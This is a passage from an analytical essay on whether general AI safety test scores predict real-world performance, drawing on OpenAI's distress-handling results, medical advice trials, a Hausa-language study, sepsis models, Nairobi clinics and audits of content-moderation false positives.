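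Some monitors pass cases to people. In 2025 OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban an account, and the company might refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. A monitor could detect both kinds of danger, but the company had to decide separately how to respond to each. The flags alleged in the Raine complaint raise the same issue.

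Monitoring for rare dangers produces many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of these users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so only about 12 per cent of its flags would be right. OpenAI similarly compares its detection to a test for a rare disease. The false alarms do little damage if a flag leads to a gentle question, but a great deal if it leads to a police visit.

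None of this helps much when the exchange is short. The rent-supplement claimant asks one question and leaves, and she may never have used the chatbot before.

### Notes carried from one chat to the next

A request for help with a farewell letter looks ordinary in a new chat, but less so if the user was talking about suicide the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries" meant for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

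In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several chats, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others. Within single long conversations, using earlier messages improved the rates by 50 and 16 per cent respectively. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The company also found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries.

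The notes contain some errors. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A misreading in one chat can now affect later ones. The time limit reduces this risk but also makes the notes less useful against harm that builds up over months. OpenAI has so far used them only for self-harm and harm to others, so they do not cover a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot.

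### Estimating a user's age

Age is a simpler piece of context. OpenAI applies stricter rules to anyone it knows or predicts to be under 18. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on that model's August update, describes some of these rules. The company trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Teenagers also get tighter limits on sexual content and gore, and reminders to take breaks.

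On deliberately difficult cases, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the rules for teenagers 98.7 per cent of the time for self-harm, 92.1 per cent for emotional reliance and 80.8 per cent for eating disorders. OpenAI ran the equivalent tests on Astra with the protections for under-18s in place. Such a score measures how the model treats a user the system has already identified as a child, and a child it mistakes for an adult gets the adult rules.

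Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are under 18, and that its age estimator identifies 90 of them but also mistakes 5 per cent of the 900 adults for children. Ten children get the adult version, and 45 of the 135 people on the children's version are adults. A stricter estimator would find more children but also restrict more adults. An adult who wants to correct the mistake may have to hand over a photograph or an identity document.

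Even a perfect age estimate is a weak indicator of vulnerability. A 35-year-old man in the middle of a manic episode would be correctly identified as an adult and given the adult version.

### Choosing a reply for everyone who might send the message

A developer can also train a model to handle requests better without knowing who sent them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in a given setting and to choose the way of responding that is best overall, because Claude usually cannot verify a user's identity. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would let them do so little.

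This is close to the blocking rule applied earlier to phishing emails and biology questions. Refusing a request because one person in a million would misuse the answer makes sense if answering that person is about a million times as bad as wrongly refusing someone else. But unlike a filter, which mostly either allows or blocks, a model can look for a reply that suits nearly everyone.

Suppose 1,000 claimants tell the city's chatbot they have $8,000 in savings. The limit applies to 950 of them, and the other 50 have exempt settlements.

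| Reply | The 950 over the limit | The 50 with exempt money |
|---|---|---|
| States the limit | Stop there, correctly | May give up a payment they are due |
| Tells everyone to apply | Fill in a long form for nothing | Can keep the payment |
| States the limit and asks about injury settlements | Answer one question | Can keep the payment |

The last reply is clearly the best, and the chatbot can give it without knowing in advance which group a claimant belongs to. For the claimant, good training could therefore achieve much of what a local test would. Training does less to stop the fraudster, because any deadline email that works for the project manager will also work for him.

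The rule is only as good as the model's information about who sends the messages. If a benefits scheme has 30 exemptions, a chatbot that asked about all of them would drive people away, so someone has to know which ones are common among claimants. The office's records or a field test might show this, but a general model has little information to estimate it from.

### OpenAI's results on distress

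The largest published gains from handling context better are in conversations with people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had greatly reduced "undesired" answers in three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

OpenAI defined undesired answers in detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. They describe the features of sensitive conversations and both ideal and undesired model behaviour. For instance, the model should not affirm delusions that may be related to mental distress, and it should support a user's relationships with other people. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the same guides to train the model and to track its performance, so part of the improvement comes from training the model on the criteria used to test it.

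More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work. Psychiatrists and psychologists from this group rated over 1,800 answers, and OpenAI used language models to grade the automated tests.

| Area | Estimated fall in undesired answers in live use | Fall found by clinicians (answers rated) | Automated score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677) | 27% → 92% |
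| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507) | 50% → 97% |

The automated scores for severe symptoms imply an 89 per cent fall in undesired answers, far more than the 39 per cent that clinicians found. But the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the gap does not prove that the automated graders were lenient. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, they found large falls, of two-fifths to a half, and their figures are the best evidence in the table because they come from professionals judging actual answers.

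#### Long conversations and the 2026 figures

In October 2025 OpenAI also reported progress in keeping its safety training from weakening during long conversations. Its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. In the later system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that its tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad answers from past models. This checks whether a model can recover from earlier bad answers.

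By 2026 OpenAI had added simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is the share of the model's replies that follow OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

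The self-harm score fell 6.6 points from June to August, a drop OpenAI calls statistically significant. OpenAI saw no matching increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity. The score counts individual replies, and a person in crisis reads many of them. If breaches were random, the chance of at least one in a conversation with 20 replies would rise from 49 to 88 per cent. Real breaches probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make both figures lower. OpenAI also built the tests from cases its models handled badly, so ordinary conversations should go better.

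In September OpenAI reported that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. The smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as the GPT-5.6 models they replaced. Progress since October 2025 has therefore been uneven, and one update can undo part of what an earlier one achieved.

Even small changes affect many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If 0.15 per cent of them still show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, that is about 1.5 million people.

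#### What outsiders found

Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent test in August 2026 that simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 variants of models released since May 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded significantly better to users in obvious crisis, which supports OpenAI's account, but they still sometimes struggled with more ambiguous requests, such as fiction and roleplay about suicide. Context matters most for these requests, because a novelist and a teenager in danger may ask for the same story.

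Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, objects that OpenAI's mental health scores only measure whether a model broke the company's policy, when what matters is whether the answer helped or harmed the user. He is right about the policy scores. The clinicians' ratings come closer to what he wants, but they too are judgements of text, and neither the scores nor the ratings measure whether fewer people came to harm. OpenAI has responded to a related gap with MentalHealthBench, an open set of tests developed with more than 80 licensed experts, which extends beyond emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships.

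### What five personal facts changed

People in distress often reveal it in what they write, but people seeking ordinary advice about health or money may never mention the facts that matter. *Safe for Whom?*, from December 2025, tested how much this missing context affects the safety of the advice, and whether users could fix the problem by disclosing more.

In the first of the paper's two studies, the researchers used language models to turn themes from 2,700 Reddit posts into questions that anyone might ask, and selected 48 of them. People with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, each with a profile of 14 facts, such as income and debts. The most vulnerable clients had several problems that made each other worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

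GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with no information about the client. Another OpenAI model, o3, rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once with the client's profile. The ratings covered the likelihood and severity of any harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards.

The judge rated the same answers with and without a profile of the client. Without a profile, it rated them about 5, or "safe". For clients of low vulnerability, the profile left the rating at 5 or raised it to 6. For those of medium vulnerability, it made little difference to the rating of financial advice but lowered that of health advice to 4. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for all three models and for both financial and health advice.

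In the second study, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, in five different wordings, and collected new answers from the same models. They chose the facts using two rankings for each theme. Ten professionals ranked the facts by relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

For highly vulnerable clients, the extra facts raised the rating from 3 to almost 4. Ratings made with the full profile were still about a point lower than those made without it. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating barely improved.

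It made no significant difference whose ranking the researchers used. On average, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones, so people say they would volunteer most of what a professional would want to know. That is encouraging, but the participants chose from a list of 14 facts, which a real user, like the rent-supplement claimant, wouldn't have.

#### Three explanations for the remaining gap

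The study cannot show why the models scored about 4, because the researchers never gave them a full profile and never had the judge rate an expert's answer. The models may have needed the nine facts they did not get, or they may have had enough facts but used them badly. The judge may also mark down almost any advice to someone with enough problems, in which case an excellent human adviser would have received a similar score.

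They did not check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings either, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on their choice of judge, instructions and scale. They are more confident in the direction of the effect, which was the same for three models in two subjects. But all the ratings came from a single judge, so a bias in that judge could have produced the same pattern every time.

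The tests also used single questions, so a model that lacked an important fact could not get it by asking the user, as an adviser would. The study therefore gives good reason to take the user's circumstances into account when evaluating advice, but weaker reason to think that models cannot learn those circumstances in a real conversation.

### What the extra context costs

The facts that make advice safer are often the ones people least want a company to hold. In *Safe for Whom?*, clients with debts, illnesses and low incomes stood to gain the most from disclosure. They would also be harmed most if a lender, an employer or an abusive partner saw the conversation. A developer that asks for such facts has to protect them, and a small deployer may not be able to.

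Monitoring also mostly affects people who are in no danger. By OpenAI's estimate, a system that checks for explicit signs of suicidal planning has to monitor more than 600 users to find one who shows them. Some people may stop confiding in a chatbot if they learn that a stranger could read the conversation, and the system would then lose that context too. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a threat of violence than for advice about savings.

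Other context is in the institution's own records. The claimant's settlement may already be in the file from last year's renewal. If the city connected the chatbot to its case files and had claimants log in, the chatbot could tell her straight away that the money does not count. That would probably help her more than any of the developer's safeguards. But only the city can do this, and it would have to keep the files accurate and prevent claimants from seeing each other's.

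Even if the city told the chatbot that the office closes lapsed claims without a phone call, the chatbot could warn the claimant but could not make the call or delay the closure. More information would not fix that, so the office would have to change its procedure.

### A test that could settle the question

A larger version of *Safe for Whom?* could show how much of the gap comes from missing facts. Some models would get all 14 facts, others could ask the client questions, and an experienced adviser with the full profile would answer the same questions as the models. Practising clinicians and financial advisers would rate the answers without knowing who had written them. If the fully informed models matched the adviser, supplying the facts would be enough. If they still scored a point lower, the models would need to use the facts better. If the adviser also scored about 4, the rating scale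 would account for most of the remaining gap.

However, ratings of advice cannot show whether contextual tests are necessary. To find out, a city could randomly assign eligible households to two versions of its chatbot. Both would use the local policy filter and the case files and would ask households questions, but the city would have field-tested only one and fixed the faults it found. It would then compare how many households in each group wrongly lost their payments. If the proportions were equal, supplying context could replace field testing, at least in services of that kind. The city would need about 2,300 households in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrongful losses from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

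## Do general test results hold where a system is used?

The case for contextual testing depends on published test scores being a poor guide to how a system performs where it is used. A city can read a model's scores for free, whereas a field test takes staff, claimants and time. If the scores were a good guide to how a chatbot would do at the benefits office, few cities would have reason to pay for a field test.

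A buyer might want to know what level of performance to expect, such as whether a model that gets 95 per cent of test questions right will give about 95 per cent of claimants what they need. Or the buyer might only want to know which of two models will serve claimants better. A score can be a bad estimate of the level and still rank the models correctly. Most of the research so far concerns the level.

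### A trial of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested the same models with and without people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

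Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK imagined themselves as the patient in one or two of these scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
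|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The 60-point gap in the first column probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because every answer had to give exactly one, and it matters more to a patient. That gap was at least 12 points on average, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. Without users, the models were also wrong about the course of action in 44 per cent of cases, so people's difficulties in using them explain only some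 of the errors.

### Where the information was lost

In conversations with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 per cent of the time on average. So the models' failure to mention one accounts for roughly 26 of the 60 points lost, and at least 34 were lost between the model's reply and the participant's answer.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to explain the earlier loss. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out details the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The rent-supplement claimant also leaves out a needed detail, her settlement. The models made mistakes too. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

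The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their answers, 38.7 per cent were relevant, so picking at random from the models' suggestions would have worked almost as well.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed it

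The researchers also gave the models 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, about the same medical conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60 per cent, the approximate pass mark. But in several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions matched to a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users answered that scenario correctly. An exam question already contains the relevant details, and nobody has to act on the answer, so exam scores can't measure either kind of loss.

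Simulated patients came closer to the results with real people. The researchers ran 300 conversations in which a language model took the participant's place, reading the scenario and consulting the chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, more than halfway from the models' score alone to real people's score. However, they chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time, no worse than the models alone.

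The simulations also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. For nearly every pairing of a model with a scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none, while real people varied. The researchers found no relationship between simulated and real scores for naming conditions, but with only ten scenarios per model, their margins of error don't rule out a modest one. These results are a reason for caution about the simulated conversations that OpenAI and Transluce use to test responses to distress, although those tests score the model's replies rather than what a user then decides.

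### No repetition with newer models

All three models are old, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the gap persists. Newer models might prompt users for missing symptoms or make the main concern clearer, and either change would address a problem seen in the transcripts. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit.

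The lack of a repetition fits a wider pattern. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) covers 11,628 reports and finds that the models studied are falling further behind the newest ones. Among rigorous studies, the paper attributes the lag to researchers' choice of models, which they could change, rather than to slow publication.

In a University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior authors, likened testing AI systems with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines. The comparison supports testing with people, but it gives weaker support for testing every deployment, because regulators don't ask each hospital to repeat a drug's trial before prescribing it. The Oxford trial was fairly general, with invented illnesses and no particular health service, so its results could inform many deployers.

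### The language and script people use

General tests can also miss a failure because they use the wrong language. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 questions about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis, each in English and Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. One question came from a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months and wanted to stop treatment, which can lead to drug-resistant infection. The team put the questions to five small models that run on ordinary computers without an internet connection, and to one of Google's much larger Gemini models.

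Two Hausa speakers independently scored the answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the large model scored 2.00 and 1.75. One small model answered many of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated language. The two models with extra medical training did no better in Hausa than the others.

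The drop in the small models' scores is large and well supported, because it is based on 60 answers in each language. A score near zero means the typical Hausa answer was wrong or unintelligible, but not necessarily dangerous. The raters judged 38 per cent of the Hausa answers harmful, or 25 per cent after the team settled how to treat unintelligible ones. Neither rater was a clinician, and their agreement on harm was poor.

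The evidence that the large model did well is much weaker than the averages suggest. Of the study's 128 answers, 120 came from the five small models and only eight from the large one, four in each language, because some of its requests failed. The averages for each illness suggest that all eight were about tuberculosis. Four harmless answers in Hausa would not be surprising even from a model that gave harmful ones a third of the time.

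A fixed list of questions was enough to find the small models' failure without a field test, provided that the questions were in Hausa and the testers used the models people would run. The team has published the list, so a clinic could reuse it.

Finding a problem with emergency text messages in Ohio took more local knowledge. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a tool that translates texts sent to 911. Its supplier advertised it for 55 languages. In September 2025, two of the researchers visited the call centre with colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali and worked with refugees and other immigrants.

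The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, but Arabic speakers usually text in their own dialects. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most of the area's Nepali speakers text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The colleague who tried it was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. The tool could have scored very well on a benchmark of standard written Nepali without any of these problems showing up.

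Court and colleagues report no error rates, so their visit cannot show how often the translation tool fails. But the visit cost very little, and the supplier had given the call centre's staff no evaluation data. The city also had human interpreters for voice calls, so the tool is a worse choice for many callers than the publicity implied. Some news coverage had presented it as a replacement for interpreters.

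### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the argument against general scores into a formula. They write the behaviour of a system in use as

*B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*)

where *M* is the model, *S* is what the deployer builds around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the setting, including users, tasks and supervision. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The clinics' systems behave differently, and no test of *M* alone could tell them apart.

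This shows that the model's score alone does not determine the result. The score could still predict the result well, because a good model might do better than a poor one under almost any instructions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues examined what 16 well-known benchmarks score. None measured whether an answer helps the user check it, for example by stating its assumptions or uncertainty. Only one gave even partial weight to the user's control over how the model works.

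They then tested whether a deployer could add this help with an instruction. They ran three models in four set-ups each, including a plain chatbot and one with instructions to help the user verify the answer. Two outside coders, who did not know which set-up they were reading, scored the 180 transcripts from 0 to 2 for this help. The instructions raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 in every set-up, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

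A deployer who copied the instructions from a service running Claude into one running GPT-4o would therefore have gained nothing, and would have learned this only by testing the instructions with GPT-4o. But the paper's conclusion that the gap "cannot be closed at the model level" goes too far, because changing the model made the instructions work. Claude Opus 4.7 is also much newer than GPT-4o, so a general test of how well models follow instructions might have predicted the difference. No users took part, so the study doesn't show that anyone checked answers more successfully.

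People who prefer general tests object that only tests of models are cheap and uniform enough to compare products. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that researchers could agree on a few standard set-ups and test every model in each. A second objection is that companies already monitor their products in use, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, speed and completed tasks measure the company's goals rather than the user's. The benefits chatbot would look successful by those measures, since the claimant got a quick answer and did not come back.

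Rankings can also change between subjects. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) scored eight models for fairness on 12 datasets, where 1 is the fairest. On legal cases, the small Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.28. On job applications the order reversed, with Llama at 0.22 and Claude at 0.71. An employer who chose a model for its fairness in legal work could have ended up with one of the worst for hiring. Closed models did generally outperform downloadable ones, so the overall scores were still somewhat informative. The tests also cover subjects rather than particular services, so many employers could share one test for hiring.

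### A precedent from hospitals

A similar dispute arose in American hospitals over a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic medical records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers then checked it on patients at other hospitals, a procedure called external validation.

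Evaluations of sepsis prediction models usually report the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would achieve 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside results for the first version of Epic's model varied by place, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is good.

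Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Epic reported results of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four other health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally.

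| Health system | Separation of patients | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This is some of the best evidence that general results can carry over. The new version separated patients at least about as well as Epic had reported, and it beat the old version at all four sites. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures to choose it would have made the right choice. However, the local adjustment may explain part of the success, so the result doesn't show that a model's performance would carry over equally well without it.

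The alert threshold did not carry over from one hospital to another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, while Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. A hospital also could not have predicted its share of false alarms from how common sepsis was there. Sepsis was less common at MetroHealth than at the other three hospitals, yet a larger share of flagged patients had it there than at Michigan. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital that adopts the model to validate it locally and plan for false alarms.

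A content filter that separates harmful from harmless messages equally well in a school and a hospital may likewise need a different threshold in each. Hospitals can check their thresholds more easily than a benefits office can, because hospital records eventually show which patients had sepsis, while the office may never learn which claimants gave up on valid claims.

### The Nairobi clinics

There is less evidence that testing a system where it is used improves results than there is that general scores mislead. The most detailed case comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, which worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for moderate concerns, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before going on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based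 Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

Penda found many faults in its tool by watching people use it. An early design gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was reluctant to take them back. Some versions recommended tests that the clinics did not offer. Once the tool was in live use, staff who sat in on visits found that it had slowed down because so many clinicians were using it at once, a problem earlier testing had missed. Penda rewrote the software so that replies took less than three seconds on average.

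From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits for errors. Penda offered only training for the first month, then began active coaching.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
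|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the later period, one patient in about 18 avoided a diagnostic error and one in 14 avoided a treatment error.

Penda had run the tool silently for the other clinicians, so it could count the alerts they would have received. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as the others, in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to help their colleagues, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

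It is unclear how much of the improvement came from coaching, because the software also became faster and the clinicians gained practice over the same weeks, and the margins of error for the two periods overlap. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of doctors also agreed only modestly on whether a record contained an error.

A later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the tool made patients healthier. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and gave clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated an effect between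 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit remains possible but a large one is unlikely.

Reviewers did find better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool. They also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases. As in the Oxford trial, much good advice went unused, with clinicians following the tool's advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases and ignoring it in 23 per cent.

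In the Nairobi studies, testing in the clinics exposed faults that would have made the tool hard to use, and the resulting version improved the care that clinicians recorded. Neither study showed that patients recovered better. The studies also did not compare the finished tool with one that had not been tested in a clinic, so they did not measure how much the testing itself contributed.

GPT-4o powered AI Consult and was one of the three models in the Oxford trial. It helped clinicians in Nairobi make fewer errors, but did not help members of the British public choose where to seek care. The two studies measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer could not have predicted both results from a single medical score for GPT-4o.

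### What would settle the point

The simplest next step is to repeat the Oxford trial with the same ten scenarios and three groups, one using GPT-4o, one using a leading model from 2026 and one using neither. With 600 answers per group, as before, the trial could reliably detect a rise of about eight percentage points in how often people name a relevant condition. If the newer model did much better than GPT-4o when tested alone, but its users did not do much better than GPT-4o's users, general progress in models would not be helping the people it is meant to help.

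That trial would still be weak evidence about rankings, because it would include only two models. Researchers would need to test more models in several real services, assign users to them at random, and compare each model's general score with what happened to its users. With eight models in one service, a correlation would have to be above about 0.7 to differ clearly from chance, but with 20 models about 0.45 would be enough. Few services could run 20 models, so several would have to pool their results.

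If models ranked in the same order from one service to the next, a small charity could choose one by its public score and limit its own testing to thresholds, languages and local exceptions. Otherwise, it would have to compare how the models performed with its own users before choosing one.

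## What filters wrongly block, and who is affected

A filter creates a new problem when it blocks something harmless, for example when a forum deletes a reply to a racist comment because the reply quotes it. Failing to block something harmful usually leaves people where they would have been without the filter. Critics argue that wrongful blocks are common and fall mainly on groups that already face abuse.

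### Why most alarms can be false

An accurate filter for any rare harm can produce mostly false alarms, like the monitor for suicidal planning. In a hypothetical example, one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Among a million messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, about 105 false alarms for each harmful message caught.

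| Filter | Harmful messages caught (of 100) | Harmless messages flagged (of 999,900) | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Wrongly flags 1%, followed by a second check | 90 | 500 | 5.5 |

The second check in the last row runs only on the flagged messages. It confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones and clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones, so it removes most of the false alarms but loses about five harmful messages that the first stage had caught. These figures assume the two stages make independent errors. The ratio of false alarms to true ones also depends heavily on how common harm is. On a forum where one message in 100 is abusive, the first filter would produce only about one false alarm for each true one.

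Someone who writes 140 harmless messages a week would have a 76 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once that week if the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, and a 1.4 per cent chance if it wrongly flags 0.01 per cent. These figures assume that the filter makes errors at the same rate for every user. An average of 1 per cent could also mean a rate of 0.5 per cent for most users and 10.5 per cent for one user in twenty, and a developer who publishes only the average would not reveal the difference.

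### An audit of five commercial services

Many websites use a moderation service from a large technology company. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. Between March and August 2024, the researchers sent the services more than five million queries from four collections of text, balanced between hateful and harmless examples. One collection contains mainly long, explicitly hateful comments, and another focuses on implied hate and stereotypes.

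| Service | Explicit: harmless text flagged | Explicit: hateful text missed | Implied: harmless text flagged | Implied: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

These collections contain many difficult cases, so error rates are probably lower in ordinary traffic. The differences between services are more informative. The same harmless comment could stay up on one website and be removed from another because their owners chose different filtering services.

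The errors also differed by the group being discussed. In a partly synthetic collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. To check whether the identity words caused the errors, the researchers changed only those words in each sentence. Compared with words for the majority group, words for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while words for Latino people mostly lowered it slightly.

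Hartmann and colleagues then classified 928 of the false positives by hand. Counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate, made up 6 to 9 per cent of each service's mistakes, dialect 1 to 7 per cent, and reclaimed slurs up to 10 per cent. For most services, plain descriptions and neutral mentions of a group made up a larger share, so the mistakes extend well beyond unusual language. The two people who classified them also judged that 2 to 13 per cent of these supposed mistakes were hateful after all, which means that some of the original labels were wrong.

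### Dialect and reclaimed slurs

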